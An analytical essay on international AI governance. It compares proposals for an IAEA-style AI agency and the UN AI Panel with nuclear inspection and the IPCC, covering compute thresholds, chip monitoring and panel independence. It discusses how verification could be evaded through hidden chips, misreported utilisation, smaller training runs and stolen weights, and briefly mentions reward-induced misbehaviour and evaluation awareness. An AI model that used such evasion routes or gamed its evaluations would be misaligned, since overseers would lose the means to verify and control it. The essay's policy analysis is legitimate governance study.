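At the end of November 2026, inspectors still had no access to any of the bombed sites. In the latest quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA is particularly worried about Iran's new enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

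The uranium is a greater worry. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has not verified this stock for almost 18 months (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of atom that powers a bomb. At 60%, Iran's stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has warned that it could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

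Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. It argues that the United States, as a member of the Board, will inevitably learn what inspectors find and could use the information to choose targets (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and point out that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away.

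Iran's argument has some basis in the rules, though it is also convenient for Iran, since keeping inspectors out hides what has happened to the uranium. The confidentiality clause allows the IAEA to give the Board specific details, and one Board member has bombed the plants in question. Iran had accepted inspections for decades before the bombing, but the IAEA's staff cannot bind the governments that read their reports to secrecy.

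Military force did not solve the enforcement problem either. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which no IAEA decision could have done. Before the strikes, the IAEA could state the size of the uranium stockpile to the nearest 100 grams, but the strikes left it unable to say where the uranium is or how much survived.

### The states with nuclear weapons

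The NPT doesn't require safeguards in the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each has volunteered to let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants, partly to answer complaints that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The state offers a list of plants, the IAEA chooses which to inspect, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards as its agreement provides.

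In 2024 the IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT covered only 10 selected facilities in total, according to a table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Their weapons programmes are entirely outside the inspection system. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the IAEA checks only particular plants and materials there, many of which foreign suppliers provided on the condition that the IAEA could check them.

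The five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto any penalty for a state that breaks rules the five don't have to follow. A country with an ally among them therefore has less to fear from an adverse report, as in Syria's case. Other states accepted this inequality in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Many of them complain that the five have not kept that promise. But without special terms, the five would probably not have joined, and the treaty would have had little effect.

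### What the system has achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Military alliances, American pressure and the cost of a bomb explain much of the difference. Inspectors also helped by making it risky to take material for weapons from declared plants. Iraq, Syria and Iran all built separate, secret facilities, which take time and money to build and which foreign intelligence services can find.

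Routine inspections also give most governments an easy way to reassure their neighbours. In 2024 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other places, and the IAEA drew some conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. A government that can rely on these conclusions about its neighbours has one less reason to start its own weapons programme.

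Sampling has also exposed a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council within a year. Although the inspectors had detected the false declaration, governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

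The IAEA has also contradicted its most powerful member, the United States. In March 2003, after three months of renewed inspections in Iraq, the agency's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway two weeks later. After more than a year of searching, American teams confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

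## Proposals for an atomic-energy-style agency for AI

Under most proposals for an "IAEA for AI", international inspectors would monitor the largest AI data centres much as the IAEA checks nuclear plants. These proposals are most detailed about computer chips because inspectors can count them, unlike a model's abilities. The agency would therefore depend on a close connection between the number of chips and the danger of the models trained on them. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures suggesting that this connection is weaker than the proposals assumed.

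### Three versions of the agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most developed plan. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check that countries and companies follow them, and spread the benefits of the technology. The IAEA similarly promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. Help with skills and computing power would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

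The plan builds on national regulation. Each government would require developers to give notice of large training runs, protect model weights and submit models to independent testing by national institutes such as AISI. The international agency would align the national rules, then monitor compliance by individual companies and data centres as well as by governments.

The agency would start by reviewing documents, and might check, for example, whether a company had reached the level of security it had promised. Later it could check chips remotely by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen ones. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors would visit data centres last, and might check only a random sample of chips for tampering with the monitoring features. Belfield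 expects this to take years, as it did at the IAEA.

The national institutes would share their test results with one another, at least confidentially, and would probably publish versions without the sensitive details. A national regulator would decide whether a company could release its model. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop selling the most advanced AI chips to countries that ignored the agency's standards. Stockpiling chips wouldn't protect a country, because new chips overtake old ones too quickly.

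That penalty is stronger than any the IAEA can impose, and it is practical because few companies make the chips. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies for many steps in the AI supply chain. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The penalty would therefore work much better against an importer such as Saudi Arabia than against the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, and accepts that critics might call the scheme unfair, as they do the NPT.

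National institutes have laid some of the groundwork by testing frontier models and forming the Network. But the Network now works only on measurement, and Belfield's proposed agency would need its members to agree on common standards.

Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (June 2025) describes a simpler agency. It would know where the largest data centres are, and its inspectors would check that no chips were missing and that nobody had smuggled out a model's weights. They would also audit the models that companies train or run there against minimum safety and security standards. Belfield leaves that testing to national institutes.

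Brundage's agency would need rigorous procedures and a very international staff, because almost every government would have to trust it to establish the facts impartially. Its findings would reassure all the participants that their rivals were at least doing the basics. Brundage leaves open who should act when a rival is not, and uses Iran to show why that matters. Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about it.

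Brundage also expects inspectors to struggle with details. They could probably track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. They might also miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. But some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, and an inspector who came every few months would find out too late. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually keep watch, but nobody knows yet how well that would work.

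OpenAI head Sam Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI. He said an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate these efforts, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) adds that he wanted immediate safeguards and warned against a dangerous centralisation of AI.

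Coordination would involve much less than the inspections and restrictions that OpenAI proposed in a 2023 article that Altman co-wrote. A call for coordination leaves open what would be inspected, who would see the findings and who would make decisions. Coordination may also be the most that the United States would accept. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the country opposes formal global structures for governing AI but may support voluntary cooperation.

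| Version | What inspectors check | Who gets the findings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Companies' compliance with common standards, large data centres and their chips; national institutes test the models | The other national institutes, and the public in a redacted form | National regulators on releases; the countries that export chips on penalties |
| Brundage | The largest data centres and the models in them | All the participating countries | Left open |
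| Altman in New Delhi | Left open | Left open | Left open; the body would coordinate regulation |

### Which inspection tools could transfer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 separate tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme, whereas critics of the comparison with the IAEA usually reject it for the organisation as a whole. The tools fall into three groups by source of information: the state's own reports, the IAEA's inspections, and other sources such as news articles or tips from other governments. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that could check how companies develop models or what computing hardware they have.

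Krawec then rated how practical each equivalent would be, considering its technical complexity, whether one country or organisation could introduce it alone, who would be willing and able to do so, and whether it would take one year or many. The ratings are Krawec's own judgements and don't come from trials.

A public database of open information gets a high rating. At the IAEA, software searches twice a day for news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. It labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant the item is. Analysts then confirm or discard each one. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

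Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about trade in uranium ore, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already do something similar in their system cards. They could add known cases of misuse, the detailed results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and announcements of outside audits. This works only if the companies are willing, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could encourage them.

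The low rating goes to the AI equivalent of the complete list of material in a nuclear plant, a basic tool of nuclear accounting. An AI developer or the operator of its data centre would submit a confidential inventory of every chip, server, storage unit and cooling system. The list is conceptually simple to draw up, but no international body has the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A database of public information needs nobody's consent, but it can't include test results that companies have kept secret. A hardware inventory would tell inspectors something new, but they can't get one until the agency exists. The two easier tools are worth having, but they would leave inspectors knowing much less about a data centre than the IAEA knows about a declared plant.

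Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material, so an AI agency would need something else to measure and a standard to measure it against. Krawec points out that no formal standards for verifying AI development exist, and recommends developing them through an international research programme, perhaps within the OECD, that would encourage American and Chinese researchers to work together.

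### What could take the place of uranium

Most proposals choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model. Inspectors can estimate it from four figures:

**Training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of training**

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the company gets only 40% of their full speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

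10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

That is three times the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The same formula gives a rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. At this speed, a company would need about 3,200 chips to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and about 32,000 to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors could use the IAEA's equation for missing material to check whether that many chips had disappeared from a data centre. The equation would probably work better for chips than for plutonium, because every advanced chip would have a unique number under Belfield's proposal, while plutonium sticks to pipes and is harder to account for.

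But even with an exact count of chips, inspectors depend on the company for the other figures. If the company claims to use 20% of the chips' speed instead of 40%, the estimate halves. The speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. In the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in a low-precision format as in a more precise one that developers also use. An inspector who assumed the wrong format would get an estimate more than four times too high or too low.

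### Anthropic's figures and what they do to thresholds

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in ability over the past few years.

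Belfield's plan assumed that frontier models would keep needing far more computing power. By 2030, a training run might be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and use as much electricity as a city of a million people. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ used less than five times as many. Belfield warned that large improvements in algorithms would make these institutions "much less motivating".

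The figures also matter for existing laws. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below that threshold, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above it. Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it affected only a few models, but Anthropic has been asking them since June 2026 to lower it to 10²⁵.

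Lowering the threshold would help, but perhaps not for long. Nesov guesses that the new training methods of 2026 cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. The table shows what would happen if methods improved that much every year. It starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and uses the same chips and 90 days as the calculation above.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed |
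|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

In this example, a threshold of 10²⁵ would stop catching such models after about two years. Faster chips would further reduce the numbers in the last column. A company would find it very hard to hide 32,000 chips and much easier to hide 1,200. The IAEA doesn't have this problem with plutonium, because better software can't cut the amount needed for a bomb by two-thirds each year, as it does with the computation needed in this example.

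This may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models. Nesov thinks the strongest, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, a developer using the new methods might still need about 10²⁶ to match Fable 5, and a threshold at that level would cover the most dangerous models for now. Developers also need enormous amounts of computing for experiments and for producing artificial training data. Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An agency could therefore count all the computing a developer uses in a year, a total that would be harder to keep below a limit than the computing for a single training run.

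Annual totals would do nothing about small groups that copy the leaders' methods. This is backslashN's worry about one proposed agreement, which would let developers publish their methods safely by having inspectors watch every computer cluster large enough to use them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, inspectors would have to watch far more places.

Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. A model can do more when its user lets it work for longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens for the attempt. Customers could therefore get very different abilities from the same model, and its training record would not show the difference.

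OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms, and developers can measure it before the later training that teaches the model to solve problems.

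Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure what a model learns in the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scores 137. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make the loss look worse with very little effect on sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. They might also respond to a limit by doing much more of the later training, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. That would be a sensible way to assess a company, but it would again require the judgement that a single number was meant to replace.

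### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by measuring what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Belfield replies that although a model is intangible, training it requires expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can monitor just as they monitor uranium enrichment. This answer holds only until training finishes. After that, an agency has to rely on the company's security, which cannot limit access to weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.

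AI capability is also much harder to measure than nuclear material. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Belfield hopes that repeated testing will produce enough evidence for governments to agree on how dangerous the models are. The law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. They are probably right about many limits, since an auditor can establish whether a company gave notice of a training run or tested a model before selling it. But a company can follow every required procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

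The IAEA doesn't rely on counting alone either, and Krawec recommends that AI inspectors likewise compare several sources of information. But the IAEA's analysts know what they are looking for, while AI inspectors would have to update their tests for every new generation of models.

Another objection is that AI has too many uses. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls verification technically almost impossible. He says this is because the most advanced work may be secret, and because the technology has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly into many other systems, and has huge numbers of users.

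Belfield responds that an agency could ignore nearly all of those users. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agency would not need to monitor phones, laptops or ordinary servers. It would still have many chips to monitor, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors who visited only those companies would miss the rest, but visiting everyone would mean spending most of their time checking harmless uses.

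States may also refuse to let inspectors in. The IAEA has decades of experience and a treaty behind it, but it still depends on states' consent, as Iran has shown. An AI agency would start without a treaty or that experience.

Belfield points out that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s did not use on-site inspections, because the Soviet Union objected to them on its territory. Each side relied instead on satellites and other means that it controlled itself. Krawec suggests testing whether satellite and thermal images could show how much energy a data centre uses. They might reveal a large data centre that a government had not declared, but they couldn't show what its chips were computing. They would also be less useful if frontier training needed fewer chips.

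Without some way to check compliance, governments may not sign an agreement. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that AI arms control will fail if countries cannot verify one another's commitments. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. That is the right approach, because verification is most needed between governments that are not friendly.

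The last objection is that inspectors might leak valuable trade secrets. This worry has obstructed inspections before. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. Belfield's remote checks would limit the risk, since the auditor wouldn't see the content of the computation. But checks that reveal so little can't show whether a model is dangerous, and judging that would require much more access.

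METR's experience shows what a company may demand in return. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

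The IAEA makes a similar bargain with the states it inspects, and this could work for AI if readers trusted the agency. China would find it harder to accept an unexplained assurance about an American model than an American reader would to accept one from METR, and the United States would have the same difficulty with an assurance about a Chinese model. Brundage is right to treat credibility as a basic requirement. An agency with inspectors from both countries might be more credible, but each government would worry about what inspectors from the other country were learning.

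### The example finding in the agency's hands

Suppose Belfield's agency exists and countries A, B and C are members. If the company trained its model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, as in the calculation above, it would have had to give notice under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations but not under one of 10²⁶. Inspectors at the data centre in country B might have confirmed that all the chips were there and in use, but this would not have shown whether the model had learned anything about biology.

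The institute in country A then tests the model and finds that it gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tells the institutes in countries B and C in confidence, which would be a great improvement on present arrangements. Country A's regulator can forbid the release. If the regulator chooses to protect the company instead, country C can still keep the product off its own market, and the agency can report that country A isn't applying the common standards.

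The other members could then stop selling advanced chips to country A. That would make the company's next model harder to train, but the company could still run the existing model on the chips it has. If country A were the United States, its allies would have to withhold components and machinery. Many of them depend on the United States for their defence, so they would probably ask for another test before doing so.

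In Brundage's version, the agency's own auditors could test the model in country B without waiting for country A. The company couldn't choose the testers, and every participating government would learn the result. Because one of those governments might want a biological weapon, the auditors would have to report that the model had failed a biology standard without describing how. Each government would then decide what to do.

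Neither version would help much if someone had already copied the weights and taken them to the fourth country. The agency's accounts would still balance, because all the chips in country B would still be in their racks.

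## The climate panel and its counterparts for AI

A scientific panel needs no inspectors and no access to data centres, so governments can set one up far more easily than an agency modelled on the IAEA. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 experts review existing research and report to governments. The idea comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But the UN Panel has to rely on what AI developers and testing institutes choose to publish, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

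### How the IPCC produces a report

Two UN bodies, the Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, founded the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC, it has 195 member governments and publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Volunteer scientists summarise what published research shows about the causes and effects of climate change and the ways to limit it. The IPCC makes no measurements of its own.

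Governments first agree on an outline for each volume, as they did for the current cycle in Hangzhou in February 2025. They also nominate scientists, and a bureau they elect picks the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must respond to every comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 sources and dealt with about 78,000 comments. They also stated how sure they were of their findings, on a scale where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

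Government delegates then meet the authors to approve a summary for policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence until the others find wording it will accept. The authors can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

Governments decide how to respond to warming in negotiations under the UN climate convention, which are separate from the IPCC. They use IPCC reports there as a common source of facts, but the reports do not require them to act.

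### What governments' approval does to the findings

Critics of line-by-line approval often point to a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. The summary under review included charts that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing, and delegates removed them. The charts stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the work on one chapter, complained that delegates had also cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. He wrote that each government had objected to whatever made it uncomfortable.

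Cuts on that scale seem to be unusual. In 2016, Katharine Mach, a climate scientist, and colleagues compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that governments' comments and approval generally made the text longer. But extra text can also soften a finding, and a word count can't show whether it did.

Governments also find it harder to disown a finding they have approved. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, they wrote into their decision that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions from 2019 levels by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035. Those figures came from an IPCC report whose summary they had approved that March. But in December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, although their delegates had let its summary pass two months earlier.

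On this evidence, government approval weakens awkward comparisons between countries more than it weakens the central scientific findings, and it gives those findings some weight in later negotiations. The trade-off would be worse for AI, because the awkward comparisons would mostly concern American and Chinese developers, and either government could block a sentence about its own companies.

Approval is also slow. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In March 2026 the IPCC's members met for four days in Bangkok without formally deciding on the timetable for a set of reports they had begun in 2023.

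### The UN Panel's mandate

The UN Panel doesn't need governments to approve its text. Its mandate comes from resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs. It may not deal with military uses of AI. The two co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

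The resolution gives the Panel no right to request data from companies or governments. It also provides no new money, so the Panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have donated. The Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the mandate, so the Panel's future could depend on what governments think of its first reports.

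At a briefing in June 2026, the developing countries' group asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, replied that it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the work. The exchange appears in a machine-made transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). India also wanted the Panel to stay out of policy. Leaving out recommendations protects the members from some political pressure, but even a very alarming finding then comes without advice on what to do.

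### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel without a vote in August 2025. Secretary-General Guterres picked 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed the applications, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UN records. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not record a vote.

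A US representative said that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. This is a strange objection because the panel has no authority over anyone. The representative's complaint that the selection was not transparent is more reasonable. The UN had to publish its criteria and invite applications, but those steps don't explain why the reviewers preferred these 40 people to the other applicants.

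The members serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. By the Panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China and the United States thus produced 88% of the models but have 10% of the seats. The gap in expertise is smaller than these figures suggest, since scientists often work abroad, but a panel chosen only for its knowledge of frontier models would have a very different membership.

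Broad membership brings in knowledge that a panel might otherwise lack. For example, the Panel reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. It also describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that told patients they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. Testers who work only in English would miss both problems. Breadth also reduces the attention each subject gets. The Panel divided its work among seven groups, and the one responsible for security also had to cover the environment.

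### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Oweke recalls that the Panel's independence from governments was contentious during the negotiations. Developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger say in nominations and to guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they settled for a vague resolution that leaves the Panel's procedures open. Those procedures matter when members disagree or a member's employer objects to a draft.

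Agreement was much wider on protecting the Panel from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Excluding them would have meant losing people who know how companies develop AI, and four members cannot outvote the other 36. But an employee may find it hard to criticise their employer's tests or to ask why a rival has published more.

The EU asked in June how the Panel manages such conflicts. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, said that members continually disclose their interests, restrict who can see drafts or attend meetings, and raise with one another any concerns about undue influence. These precautions are sensible, but if the disclosures stay inside the Panel, outsiders cannot check whether the precautions work.

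Governments also wanted to keep the UN itself at a distance, since its agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Oweke says governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on many agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with help from several agencies. The people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of substance, which should limit the office's influence over the text.

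### The July 2026 report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online ones. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. The Panel warns that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

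The members list other technical problems besides evaluation awareness. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. An AI agent that works for hours with many tools is harder to test than a chatbot, and several agents together may fail in ways that none would alone.

The Panel describes several responses. Testers can replace quizzes with tasks in realistic computer environments, though these cost more to build. With white-box access, they can look for dishonesty in a model's internal activity. After release, they can monitor the model through incident reports and anonymised usage records. The Panel also wants testers to examine the whole product in use, not just the model.

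Little of this was new to specialists. It is valuable because the members who agreed to it include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. But the need to agree can weaken a panel's findings even when governments don't interfere. Ressa told the General Assembly that governments would be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to move towards the centre.

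The Panel gave no one a veto. At the end of the drafting, each member could read the whole text and either sign off or record a disagreement at the end of the report, and none recorded a disagreement. The members declare broad agreement with the findings but do not have to endorse every point.

The Panel could not reach a confident conclusion about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but it considers the extent of the danger, and the conditions under which someone could deliberately cause a pandemic, "poorly understood". Companies may hold evidence that would help clarify both.

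### The International AI Safety Report

The UN Panel drew on an older and narrower review, the International AI Safety Report, which covers the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them. Governments commissioned the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries nominated experts to an advisory panel that could comment on drafts, but its writers had full discretion over the text, so no government could remove a sentence.

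This arrangement produces reports faster than the IPCC's. The first full report came out in January 2025 and an interim update that October, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The update argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". A second full report followed in early 2026.

| Body | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
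| IPCC | Member governments | Governments approve the summary by consensus | Every five to seven years |
| UN Panel | The members, within the General Assembly's mandate | The members; one who disagrees can record it but not block the report | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and authors, within the task governments gave them | The authors | About yearly, with updates |

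Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN Panel had relied on the older International AI Safety Report for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The Panel's warning that safety depends on developers' goodwill, for instance, comes from that report. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

The UN Panel still adds something because the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, appointed its members. A government that ignored a review commissioned at a British summit may find it harder to dismiss one from a body it helped to appoint. The United States is an exception because it voted against the appointments.

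### Can a panel keep up?

Bengio told the General Assembly that the evidence will always lag behind the technology. Researchers need months or years to study an effect and publish the results, and companies release products without waiting for them. The Panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments can either act now with too little evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late. Bengio suggested that governments consider the stakes as well as the probability, as risk managers do in other fields.

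The Panel's first report was soon out of date. In July it gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though it let the model use tools, so the figures may not be directly comparable. If Anthropic keeps releasing a version about every ten weeks, it will release about five between annual reports and about 30 during a six-year IPCC cycle.

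Faster work leaves less time for checking. The July report describes a "1,000% surge" in the rate at which Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found security flaws with AI. But it also gives a rise from 20 or 30 fixes a month to 423, which is an increase of at least 1,300%. This error is harmless, and the IPCC has made mistakes despite its long reviews. In 2007 it wrongly reported that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Still, the UN Panel will need more outside review if governments are to rely on its reports for decisions about dangerous models. It plans to consult experts more widely for later reports.

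Thematic briefs could help with urgent subjects, although Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The EU has asked for briefs on cybersecurity and on malicious use by people outside governments. The Panel's planned subjects include the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

The second brief appeared on 22 November 2026, the day before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel advised countries that they can benefit from AI without frontier models, for example by adapting downloadable models to local languages, and that they could avoid many AI risks this way. This approach may help countries avoid dependence on foreign suppliers, but it does not protect them against a biological weapon that someone abroad makes with a frontier model.

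### What the Panel cannot read

The IPCC also depends on published research, but nobody controls the supply. Universities and public agencies run weather stations and satellites, and share much of the data. In the late 1970s and 1980s, scientists at the oil company Exxon privately made quite accurate forecasts of global warming. Other scientists reached the same conclusion despite the company's secrecy, because they could study the same atmosphere.

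A scientist outside an AI company cannot study an unreleased model in this way, and can usually test a released one only with its safeguards on. The Panel can read system cards and METR's public reports, but not the evidence that companies asked METR to remove. It has no right to see AISI's private findings, the results of the classified American tests or the documents that companies give the EU AI Office.

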